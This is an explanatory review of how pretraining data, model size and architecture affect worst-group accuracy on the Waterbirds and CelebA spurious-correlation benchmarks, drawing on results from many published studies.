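# How pretraining data, model size and architecture affect worst-group accuracy in image classification

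## What do worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds and CelebA measure?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, after training on pictures that people have labelled. Suppose the classes are waterbirds and landbirds, and nearly every waterbird in the training pictures has water behind it. The trained classifier will almost always label a gull over the sea correctly. If the same gull is in front of a bamboo forest, the classifier will quite often label it a landbird, because almost all the training pictures with forest backgrounds showed landbirds.

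This failure barely affects average accuracy, since gulls in forests are rare. Researchers who study it therefore also report worst-group accuracy, mostly on the Waterbirds and CelebA datasets. Nearly all of them start from a pretrained network, one already trained on a large general collection of images, and adapt it to the new task. These networks and their training collections have grown enormously, which raises the question of whether larger networks still mislabel gulls in forests.

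### Groups, and the accuracy of the worst one

In Waterbirds, the bird is the core feature, the property that defines the class. The background is a spurious attribute, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't define it. Each combination of a label and a spurious attribute value is a group, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the minority groups because they are rare in the training data.

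Write *f* for the classifier, *G* for the set of groups and *n_g* for the number of test images in group *g*. The accuracy on a group is the share of its images that *f* labels correctly, and worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest of these shares:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g\in G}\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$$

Some papers instead use worst-group error, the largest error rate over the groups, which equals one minus WGA. Average accuracy is a weighted mean of the group accuracies, $\sum_g \alpha_g \mathrm{Acc}_g$, where the weights $\alpha_g$ sum to one. The worst-group gap is average accuracy minus WGA, in percentage points.

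Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all training images, regardless of group. A group with 1% of the images supplies 1% of the terms in that average, so mistakes on it raise the average very little.

### The two datasets

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created Waterbirds, a dataset of artificial images, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, using its pixel-level outlines, and pasted them onto scenes from another collection, Places. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. The waterbird class contains seabirds, such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes. All other species are landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each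 class appear on the matching background.

That leaves 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land. A rule that used only the background would get 95% of the training set right but have a WGA of zero.

CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labeled for 40 yes-or-no attributes. Sagawa and colleagues used "blond hair" as the class and "male" as the spurious attribute, and kept the official split into training, validation and test images. The correlation occurs naturally in the collection, where 94% of the blond celebrities are women.

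The table gives the size of each group, with test counts from *Mind the GAP* (2024). The last column gives an ordinary ERM model's accuracy on each group, as measured in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images | ERM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99.3 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 73.3 |
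| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 72.6 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 96.3 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 9,767 | 95.1 |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 7,535 | 99.3 |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 2,480 | 89.1 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 180 | 47.2 |

Sagawa and colleagues split each class in the Waterbirds test set evenly between the two backgrounds, because 5% of a small test set would have left too few minority images for a stable estimate. A plain average over the test images therefore measures accuracy on a distribution where half of all waterbirds appear against forest backgrounds. To estimate average accuracy on the training distribution, they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. With the accuracies in the table, the weighted average is 97.3% and the plain average is about 86%. *Change is Hard* (Yang,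 Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the plain average, 84.1% for its ERM model, and most of the gap between that figure and a weighted average of 97.3% comes from the averaging method.

The label is much less correlated with the spurious attribute in CelebA than in Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, the background nearly determines the label. In CelebA, 98% of the men in the training set are not blond, but only 24% of the women are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everyone. Yang and colleagues measured these correlations with normalized mutual information, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly correlated), and found 0.67 between label and background in Waterbirds and 0.11 between hair color and gender in CelebA.

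Yet the worst group in CelebA has far lower accuracy. This is probably partly because blond people of either sex make up only 15% of the training set, so a model trained with ERM tends to predict "not blond". Blond women fit the usual link between hair colour and sex, but their accuracy is still only 89.1%, the second lowest of the CelebA groups. Liu and colleagues also suspect that label imbalance plays a role. A worst-group score on CelebA therefore reflects both the rarity of blond people and the rarity of men among them.

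CelebA's worst group, blond men, has only 180 test images, so a single image changes WGA by more than half a point. The standard error on a score near 47% is close to four points. On Waterbirds, with 642 test images in the worst group, it is a little under two. Small differences between two backbones on CelebA therefore mean very little.

### Does a low score show reliance on the background?

*Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) treats the worst-group gap as a measure of how far a classifier relies on spurious correlations. Results on Waterbirds directly support that reading. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained the same network on several versions of the dataset. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 73.8% with the normal training set's 95% correlation, 91.9% with no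 correlation, and 38.4% with a perfect correlation, which leaves no minority images. The model trained on the normal version reached 93.7% when tested on birds against plain grey, which shows that it could recognize the birds but was misled by the backgrounds.

In the same experiment, a model trained only on birds against grey backgrounds could not have learned a link between scenery and label, yet it scored only 75.2% on the normal test images. Some of its errors may come from unfamiliar clutter behind the bird. The jump to 91.9% with balanced backgrounds is still hard to explain without the correlation between background and label, so the usual interpretation mostly holds.

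Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, judged datasets by whether ERM fails on some groups, whether the dataset separates good remedies from bad ones, and whether its results agree with those from other datasets of similar difficulty. Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three criteria, but several popular alternatives do not. However, remedies' scores on Waterbirds correlate only mildly with their scores on CelebA, and the best remedy on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of 60 classes of objects in varied surroundings. A remedy's gain on one of these datasets is therefore weak evidence for a gain on another, and there is no obvious reason why backbones would be different.

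Some labels in the original Waterbirds are also wrong, so a model that classified every bird correctly would score below 100% on it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a "Corrected Waterbirds" with repaired labels.

### Backbones and what they train on

A network's backbone turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A final linear layer turns the features into a score for each class.

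The standard backbone in this field is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, layer after layer. ResNets add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, which makes deep networks trainable. BiT (Big Transfer) is Google's family of ResNets pretrained on larger datasets, and many of them are much wider and deeper than ResNet-50.

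ConvNeXt is a later convolutional family that borrows design choices from transformers, such as larger filters and fewer activation functions. It has no attention layers, though people sometimes group it with transformers because of its age and scores.

A vision transformer (ViT) splits the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and processes them as a sequence. In every layer, attention lets each patch draw on information from all the others. In a name like ViT-B/16, "B" is the model size (base) and 16 is the patch width in pixels.

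The pretraining dataset ImageNet-1k holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, all with labels that people checked. ImageNet-21k, which some papers call ImageNet-22k, extends it to about 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, many of which distinguish between similar species.

Web-scale datasets use the text that came with each image instead of careful labels. Meta trained its SWAG models to predict hashtags on 3.6 billion Instagram images. CLIP-style models learn to match images with their captions. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs, and the public LAION-2B dataset has 2.32 billion.

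### Four ways to use a pretrained network

In full fine-tuning, researchers replace a pretrained network's final layer with a new one for the target task and continue training all the weights on the target dataset. Unless a paper specifies otherwise, they use ERM, which does not correct for the imbalance between groups.

A linear probe freezes the backbone and trains only a new linear classifier on the features the backbone computes for the target training set. The features can't adapt to the task, but the classifier trains on the skewed data and can still learn to rely on the background.

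Kirichenko and colleagues based deep feature reweighting (DFR) on the observation that a fine-tuned network usually has good features for the bird but gives the background too much weight in its last layer.

1. Fine-tune the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, skewed training set.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Take the validation images, which carry group labels. Keep every image of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups. With the standard validation sets this gives 133 images per group on Waterbirds and 182 on CelebA.
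4. Compute the features of these images and fit a new final layer to them by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune, and half of the validation data serves for tuning it before the final fit.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the resulting weights.

With a ResNet-50, this raised WGA from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets.

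Zero-shot classification involves no training on the target dataset. A CLIP-style model places images and sentences in one shared space, so a researcher can write a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and assign each image to the nearest description. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) covers models of this kind on the same Waterbirds and CelebA groups. Worst-group accuracy means something different for these models because they are not trained on data with the 95% correlation, so any link they have between forests and landbirds comes from their web pretraining data. *SpurLens* (2025), which concerns language models that take images as input, suggests that such a model may also fail on Waterbirds because a bird pasted onto any lake looks odd.

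Scores from different training procedures can't be ranked together. Kirichenko and colleagues report about 75% on Waterbirds for a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and 93% after DFR. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports 88.2% from fitting only a DFR layer on the original ImageNet features, without fine-tuning. All three results use the same backbone but differ in training and, above all, in access to a few hundred images with the correlation removed. Comparing a small network after DFR with a large one after ERM is therefore mostly a comparison of DFR with ERM.

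Papers may use different data under the name Waterbirds. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a split whose skewed validation set has 13 waterbirds on land, compared with 133 in the standard split. DFR run on this split would have about a tenth of the usual images per group.

### The usual starting point

Most work on these datasets starts with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k and fine-tuned with ERM. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still uses an ImageNet ResNet-50. The ERM baseline's WGA is roughly 69 to 73% on Waterbirds and in the 40s on CelebA, though published figures vary more widely.

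| ResNet-50 with ERM | Waterbirds WGA (%) | CelebA WGA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 60.0 | 41.1 |
| Izmailov and colleagues | 68.8 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1 | 57.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6 | 47.2 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9 | 46.9 |

The ERM baseline in Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, falls in the same range, at 73.2% and 44.6%.

Much of the spread comes from how each team chose its settings and when it stopped training. Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence with standard settings. Liu and colleagues chose the settings with the best WGA on validation images, which requires group labels. Yang and colleagues got 57.6% on CelebA when they chose settings by worst-class accuracy, without group labels, and 62.6% when they used group labels. In their separate comparison of backbones, an ImageNet-1k ResNet-50 scored 67.0% on Waterbirds without group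 labels for selection and 76.5% with them.

Training settings can matter even more than that. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM training on Waterbirds after one pass through the data, WGA was 6.7%. In another run, with a very strong penalty on large weights, it was 21.3%. Average accuracy in those two runs was 93.8% and 95.7%, against 97.3% for the run that reached a WGA of 60.0%, so the large differences in WGA barely showed in the average.

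## How well does average accuracy predict worst-group accuracy?

A network with better features should make fewer mistakes on every group, including waterbirds in forests. So when a large, well-pretrained backbone has a higher WGA than a ResNet-50, the gain may just reflect a general improvement in accuracy. Alternatively, the backbone may rely less on the background than other networks with the same average accuracy. To distinguish these explanations, researchers plot WGA against average accuracy for many models and fit a trend to estimate the WGA expected at a given average accuracy.

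### Accuracy on the line

The best-known plots of this kind come from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests to vision transformers, and measured each one's accuracy on in-distribution and out-of-distribution test images. The in-distribution images came from the same source as the training images. The out-of-distribution images differed in some systematic way, for example because another team had collected them later.

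On many pairs of test sets, plotting the models' accuracy on one set against their accuracy on the other gave a nearly straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in-distribution accuracy accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a re-created test set. Changing the architecture, training time or number of training images moved models along the line but rarely off it.

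The relationship between the two accuracies is linear only after rescaling. Miller and colleagues applied the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, to both accuracies, which makes the step from 98% to 99% as large as the step from 60% to 70%.

One of their pairs, from FMOW, uses worst-group accuracy. FMOW contains satellite images in 62 classes of buildings and land use, and its out-of-distribution score is the accuracy on the worst-performing world region in later years. The linear fit across 162 models had an R² of 0.984. But the linear relationship did not hold for some other shifts. On Camelyon17, where the test images show tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the new hospital's images.

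Miller and colleagues also offer a simple model of why lines appear. Two classes, $y=\pm1$, form Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions with means $\pm\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The shift changes the mean to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the spread to $\gamma\sigma$. A linear classifier trained without any knowledge of $\Delta$ then satisfies, with high probability,

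$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}})$$

with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights, so the shift costs every classifier the same factor.

Spurious correlations violate the assumption about $\Delta$. Moving a waterbird from a lake to a forest changes the image along a direction that predicted the label in training, so the drop in accuracy depends on how much weight each classifier put on the background. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can become highly non-linear when the shift direction depends on the classifiers. They also note that pretraining data may contain information about the shift, which is a theoretical reason to expect some backbones to land above the line.

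### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already given a name to the distance from the trend. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with standard accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is its actual shifted accuracy minus that prediction. With WGA in place of shifted accuracy, the definition becomes

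$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{WGA}(f)-\beta(\mathrm{Avg}(f))$$

They fitted $\beta$ only to the 78 standard models among the 204 in their collection, leaving out models with special robustness training or extra data. A model on the trend has $\rho=0$.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the standard models follow the line $\Phi^{-1}(\beta(x))=\Phi^{-1}(x)-1.28$, and four backbones score as follows.

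| Invented backbone | Average (%) | Predicted WGA (%) | Measured WGA (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| B | 97.5 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| C | 95.0 | 64 | 72 | +8 |
| D | 90.0 | 50 | 55 | +5 |

Backbone B has the highest worst-group accuracy, 11 points above A's, but its effective robustness is zero because its higher average accuracy fully accounts for the gain. C's average accuracy is no higher than A's, yet its worst-group accuracy is eight points higher. B is still the best choice if the only goal is to misclassify the fewest waterbirds.

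D beats its predicted worst-group accuracy but is still nine points below A. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy under distribution shift compared with the starting model. They want both relative robustness and the gain over the prediction to be positive.

Effective robustness is also easy to inflate. Miller and colleagues point out that a model that guesses at random on some of the images lands above the line. If backbone A flips a coin on half of all images, its average drops to 72.5% and its WGA to 57%. The line predicts a WGA of about 25% at that average, so the degraded classifier has an effective robustness of +32 points.

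Real gains have been much smaller. On new test sets for ImageNet classes, Taori and colleagues found that architecture made little difference beyond its effect on standard accuracy. The main exceptions were models with far more training data, such as a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes (+2.1 points) and several models trained on a billion Instagram images (+1.5). A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images showed no gain (−0.23), so a large dataset was not always enough. None of these tests included groups with a reversed correlation.

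### How little the worst group weighs

A change in one group's accuracy moves the average by that change times the group's weight. If groups are weighted by their share of the training set, waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2% (56 of 4,795 images) and blond men in CelebA have a weight of 0.9% (1,387 of 162,770). If a model went from mislabeling every blond man to labeling them all correctly, its average accuracy would rise by 0.9 percentage points.

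A more realistic gain of ten points on blond men adds 0.09 points to average accuracy. CelebA has 19,962 test images, so an average near 96% has a standard error of about 0.14 points, which is larger than the gain.

The same arithmetic shows how high an average must be before it guarantees anything about the worst group. Put all of a model's errors into the smallest group, with weight $\alpha_{\min}$, and the result is

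$$\mathrm{WGA}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\mathrm{Avg}}{\alpha_{\min}}$$

Average accuracy guarantees a WGA above zero only when it exceeds 98.8% on Waterbirds or 99.1% on CelebA. Fine-tuned CelebA models reach an average accuracy of about 96%, so their WGA could be as low as zero. If average accuracy and WGA correlate across backbones, it is because something else, such as generally better features, improves both.

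The plain average over the Waterbirds test images gives waterbirds on land a weight of 11%, so part of any correlation between that average and worst-group accuracy is built in. A fit that uses the plain average therefore can't be compared with one that weights the groups by their training proportions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* still uses the training proportions.

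### What 78 fine-tuned backbones show

Izmailov and colleagues tested the line most directly on these datasets. They fine-tuned 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA and 40 on FMOW, all with ERM, and plotted WGA against average accuracy weighted by training proportions. The models ranged from AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, to ConvNeXt XLarge and the largest vision transformers. Some were pretrained on ImageNet-1k and some on ImageNet-22k, and a few were pretrained without labels.

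On FMOW, the relation between average accuracy and worst-group accuracy (WGA) was roughly linear, in agreement with Miller and colleagues. On Waterbirds, many models had a WGA near 20%, and among these, average accuracy barely predicted WGA. The best models did far better, and one ConvNeXt Large reached a WGA of 88.9%.

On CelebA the relation did not hold among the best models, which all had a WGA between 40% and about 50%. A ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1k had the highest WGA, 51%, with an average accuracy of 95.45%. ConvNeXt XLarge had a higher average, 96.2%, but a lower WGA. Its 0.75-point lead in average accuracy is nearly as large as blond men's entire weight in that average, so most of the lead must come from the other three groups.

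The ResNet-101 may rank first partly by luck. The test set has few blond men, so scores on them are noisy, and the highest of 78 noisy scores will usually be a lucky one. Scores also vary between training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points across three runs of the same ResNet-50 on CelebA. The top CelebA models are therefore probably indistinguishable on the worst group, whatever their average accuracy.

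A second problem is that Izmailov and colleagues used the same learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for every backbone on a given dataset, and they acknowledge that these settings suited some of the vision transformers badly. This may be why some of the models are in the low Waterbirds cluster. The pattern is much more regular after DFR, which changes only the final layer. WGA then rises almost linearly with average accuracy on all three datasets.

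FMOW probably gives a straighter line because its groups are world regions, and every region can contain all 62 classes. A model may do worse in a region with few training images, but no group consists of images that break the patterns the model learned elsewhere.

### When the trend bends or reverses

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets. Three datasets had a spurious correlation, including a version of Waterbirds with an 80% correlation, and the other three had a rare subpopulation but no spurious correlation. Each model started from one of five ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks, and the models varied in learning rate, batch size and training time.

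Liang and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on the majority subpopulation against their accuracy on the minority and found a curve, which they call a moon shape. On part of it, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. After the probit transform, the plots were straight lines for the datasets without a spurious correlation but stayed curved for the three with one. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10 images, strengthening the correlation while keeping the number of training images fixed made the curve bend more.

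These subpopulations are not the groups behind WGA, however. In Waterbirds, their minority is every bird on a land background, which includes the many landbirds that fit the usual pattern. Their theorem for the accuracy gap between the subpopulations also shows a second way for a gap to arise:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{P(Y{=}1)\,P(Y{=}0)}{P(Z{=}1)\,P(Z{=}0)}\;|\pi_1-\pi_0|\;|\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{TNR}|$$

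Here $Y$ is the class, $Z$ is the subpopulation, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of each class in the majority subpopulation, and TPR and TNR are the accuracies on the two classes. The proof assumes that images of a given class look the same in both subpopulations, which is false when the subpopulations are backgrounds. Under that assumption, a gap appears only when the model favors one class and that class is more common on one background. Some of the moon shape may therefore come from differences in how much models favor "waterbird" or "landbird", and only the rest from reliance on the background.

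A spurious correlation alone doesn't always reverse the trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 ImageNet-pretrained ResNets and DenseNets on a version of FMOW in which region correlated with the label. With correct labels, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together. The correlation turned negative when they added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and trained until the models had memorized every wrong label. Among models that hadn't memorized them all, the correlation was weaker but still positive.

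They argue that a model can fit a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of the image, which change under distribution shift. In their simulations with noisy labels, more training data improved in-distribution accuracy and made out-of-distribution accuracy worse. The label noise in Waterbirds is far below 0.5, so this mechanism probably plays only a small part there.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line, which suggests that those datasets hardly test for spurious correlations. The image datasets in the audit came from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections,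 according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). FMOW belongs to WILDS, so by this argument its linear trend is poor evidence about accuracy on groups that break a spurious correlation, such as gulls in forests.

Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest drain, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Stanford HAI uses this as its example of a dangerous shortcut. Yet when Izmailov and colleagues trained 40 models on chest X-rays, worst-group performance rose roughly linearly with overall performance. Their data contained no healthy patients with a drain, so a model could treat the drain as proof of illness without doing worse on any group. This linear relationship can therefore appear despite a known shortcut if the test leaves out the images that would expose it.

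A strong linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can still hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches an out-of-distribution test set for images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. In widely used benchmarks, it found coherent subsets of such images, some containing more than half of the test set. Any such search will find a few images by chance, so the evidence is the size and coherence of the subsets. Waterbirds needs no search because its creators labeled the difficult group in advance.

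### What a line through few high scorers can show

Effective robustness is measured against a fitted trend, so it depends on how reliable that trend is. If most models cluster near 20% WGA and a few score above 80%, those few largely determine the slope. R² can then be fairly high even if average accuracy explains none of the variation in WGA within the cluster. There may also be few models between the two groups to check the trend's predictions in that range.

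The trend may also not be a straight line. Taori and colleagues found a bend in results on ImageNet-A, a test set of images that a ResNet-50 had mislabeled. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than that network scored near chance, while accuracy rose steeply among better models. If Waterbirds has a similar bend, a line fitted to the weak models would make every strong model appear to have large effective robustness. A line fitted to all the models would understate the strong models' effective robustness, because their own results would pull the line toward them.

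The high-scoring models also tend to share several advantages. The ConvNeXt Large that reached 88.9% was large, recent and pretrained on ImageNet-22k, and a scatter plot can't show which of these was responsible. Separating their effects requires comparing pairs of models that differ in one respect and have about the same average accuracy.

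## How much does the pretraining dataset matter?

Of those advantages, the pretraining dataset is the easiest to vary on its own, because research groups publish weights for the same architecture pretrained on different datasets. A ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-1k has the same layers as one pretrained on billions of Instagram posts. If both get the same fine-tuning on Waterbirds, a difference in WGA comes from the pretraining or from chance.

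### No pretraining at all

In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) trained a ViT-B on Waterbirds from random weights and from pretrained ones, and averaged the results over five runs. With ERM, the randomly initialized model reached an average accuracy of 65.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 4.5%, while the pretrained model reached 95.5% and 80.1%.

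The 65.1% average for the network without pretraining is probably the plain average over the test images, since a network that relied on the background would do far better on the weighted one. On the plain average, a classifier that always answered "landbird" would do better, at 78%. One that used only the background would get 50%, with a WGA of zero, and the network without pretraining isn't far from that.

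Kulkarni and colleagues also tried Just Train Twice, which trains one model, finds the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those images. Starting from random weights and using group labels to choose the final model, they raised WGA to 49.9%. But average accuracy was only 56.2%, which is close to guessing when there are two classes. The network had barely learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so extra weight on waterbirds in forests could do little to help.

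The Waterbirds training set is very small for training a model from scratch. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, it did far worse than the pretrained versions on Waterbirds and FMOW, but the gap was much smaller on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds. Pretraining therefore seems to partly make up for a lack of task data. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because the randomly initialized model also did badly on FMOW, which has about 77,000 training images.

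Some papers use "from scratch" to describe models that were pretrained. *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations* (Mehta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) reports in its abstract that standard training from scratch reaches 72% WGA on Waterbirds. Its results table shows that this model is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, with a WGA of 72.6%. "From scratch" there means training all the weights on the bird images, whereas Mehta and colleagues' own method trains only a linear classifier.

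### From ImageNet to Instagram

Yang and colleagues compared pretraining datasets by fine-tuning ResNet-50s and ViT-Bs on Waterbirds and two other image datasets. They used only weights from public repositories, so some combinations are missing, such as a ResNet-50 pretrained on SWAG.

As in their main benchmark, they chose the final model by worst-group accuracy on the validation images when they used group labels, and by the lower of the two class accuracies when they didn't.

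| Backbone | Pretraining dataset | WGA (%), chosen with group labels | WGA (%), chosen without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 51.2 | 49.4 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| ViT-B | SWAG | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k | 74.5 | 74.5 |

The ViT-B gains about 19 points from ImageNet-21k and another 13 from SWAG. Yang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining dataset affects worst-group accuracy far more than the architecture or the pretraining method, and that larger datasets almost always help.

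The ResNet-50 doesn't fit that conclusion. Pretraining it on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k lowers its WGA by 2.0 points under one selection rule and raises it by 7.5 under the other. The ImageNet-21k score is the same in both columns, so the two results differ only because the rules select different trained versions of the ImageNet-1k model. In the main benchmark, the WGA of this ImageNet-1k ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs.

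With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. Neither ResNet-50 difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. The ViT-B's two successive gains are each two to three times that standard deviation, and its total gain of more than 30 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, also found that ImageNet-21k pretraining helped a ViT more than a ResNet on Waterbirds. In five trials of each backbone, it raised the WGA of a supervised ViT-B/16 from 76.3% to 88.5%, but that of a ResNet-50 only from 80.7% to 82.9%. They call the method ERM, but they filled each training batch with equal numbers of images from every group. This requires group labels for the training images and removes much of the imbalance, so their scores are higher than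 those from plain ERM.

They also trained the same backbones with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of the smaller ImageNet raised the ViT-B/16's worst-group accuracy from 87.0% to 92.6% and lowered the ResNet-50's from 87.6% to 86.6%. Across both studies, the larger dataset clearly helps the transformer and makes little difference to the ResNet-50.

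Scores from separate studies are much harder to compare. The ImageNet-21k ViT-B in the table above has a WGA of 69.9%, while Ghosal and colleagues, cited by Izmailov and colleagues, reached 89.3% with a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the same dataset. This difference is as large as the one between ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k in Yang and colleagues' results, so a different training recipe could hide or mimic the effect of a larger pretraining dataset.

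### Linear classifiers on frozen networks

Mehta and colleagues used linear probes, so the skewed Waterbirds data couldn't change the pretrained features. They tested 18 networks, including ResNets, vision transformers and RegNetYs. RegNetYs are a family of convolutional networks whose names give the computation needed per image, so a 16GF model needs 16 billion operations.

For each network, Mehta and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy, and averaged over three runs. Choosing the combination this way requires group labels for the validation images, although training uses none.

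The table shows WGA on Waterbirds for networks that Mehta and colleagues tested with SWAG weights. In the last column, the network trained on SWAG and then on labeled ImageNet-1k images before it was frozen.

| Frozen backbone | ImageNet-1k | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-16GF | 64.6 | 80.8 | 83.1 |
| RegNetY-32GF | 67.2 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| RegNetY-128GF | – | 84.4 | 87.4 |
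| ViT-B/16 | 65.3 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7 | 78.9 | 87.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 82.1 | 90.1 |

The best result, 90.1%, comes from the largest transformer. Mehta and colleagues compare it with 89.2% for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with GroupDRO, which needs a group label for every training image. The 0.9-point difference is no larger than the spread between their own runs, so the two results are best treated as tied. That is still a strong result for a linear classifier trained without group labels.

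All 16 networks pretrained only on ImageNet did much worse, with WGAs between 57.8% (ViT-B/32) and 69.7% (ResNet-50). For networks with both ImageNet and SWAG weights, SWAG adds 10 to 16 points. The comparison has no ImageNet-only versions of the RegNetY-128GF and ViT-H/14, so the gap between the ResNet-50's 69.7% and the ViT-H/14's 90.1% reflects both more data and a much larger network.

The extra training on ImageNet-1k adds two to three points for most networks, but about eight for the ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14. The gains probably come from ImageNet-1k's careful labels, since Instagram hashtags often describe something other than the main object in a picture. The number of images can hardly explain the gains, because ImageNet-1k is tiny compared with the 3.6 billion Instagram images.

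Linear classifiers are also sensitive to how the features are scaled. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* recommends whitening, which transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Mehta and colleagues do not describe this step, which might change the gaps between their networks.

### Is the gain larger than average accuracy predicts?

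Mehta and colleagues report average accuracy alongside WGA, so readers can check for effective robustness. The frozen ResNet-50 has an average accuracy of 85.1%, 15 points above its WGA, while the ViT-H/14 has an average of 95.2% and a gap of 5 points. They conclude that large networks pretrained on large datasets have a smaller gap.

A fixed trend would also produce a smaller gap as accuracy rises, because all the groups approach 100% together. A line fitted to the probit-transformed accuracies of the 16 ImageNet-only networks predicts a WGA of about 88% at the ViT-H/14's average accuracy, compared with a measured 90.1%. All 12 networks with SWAG pretraining lie within 3.5 points of that line, and they average about one point above it.

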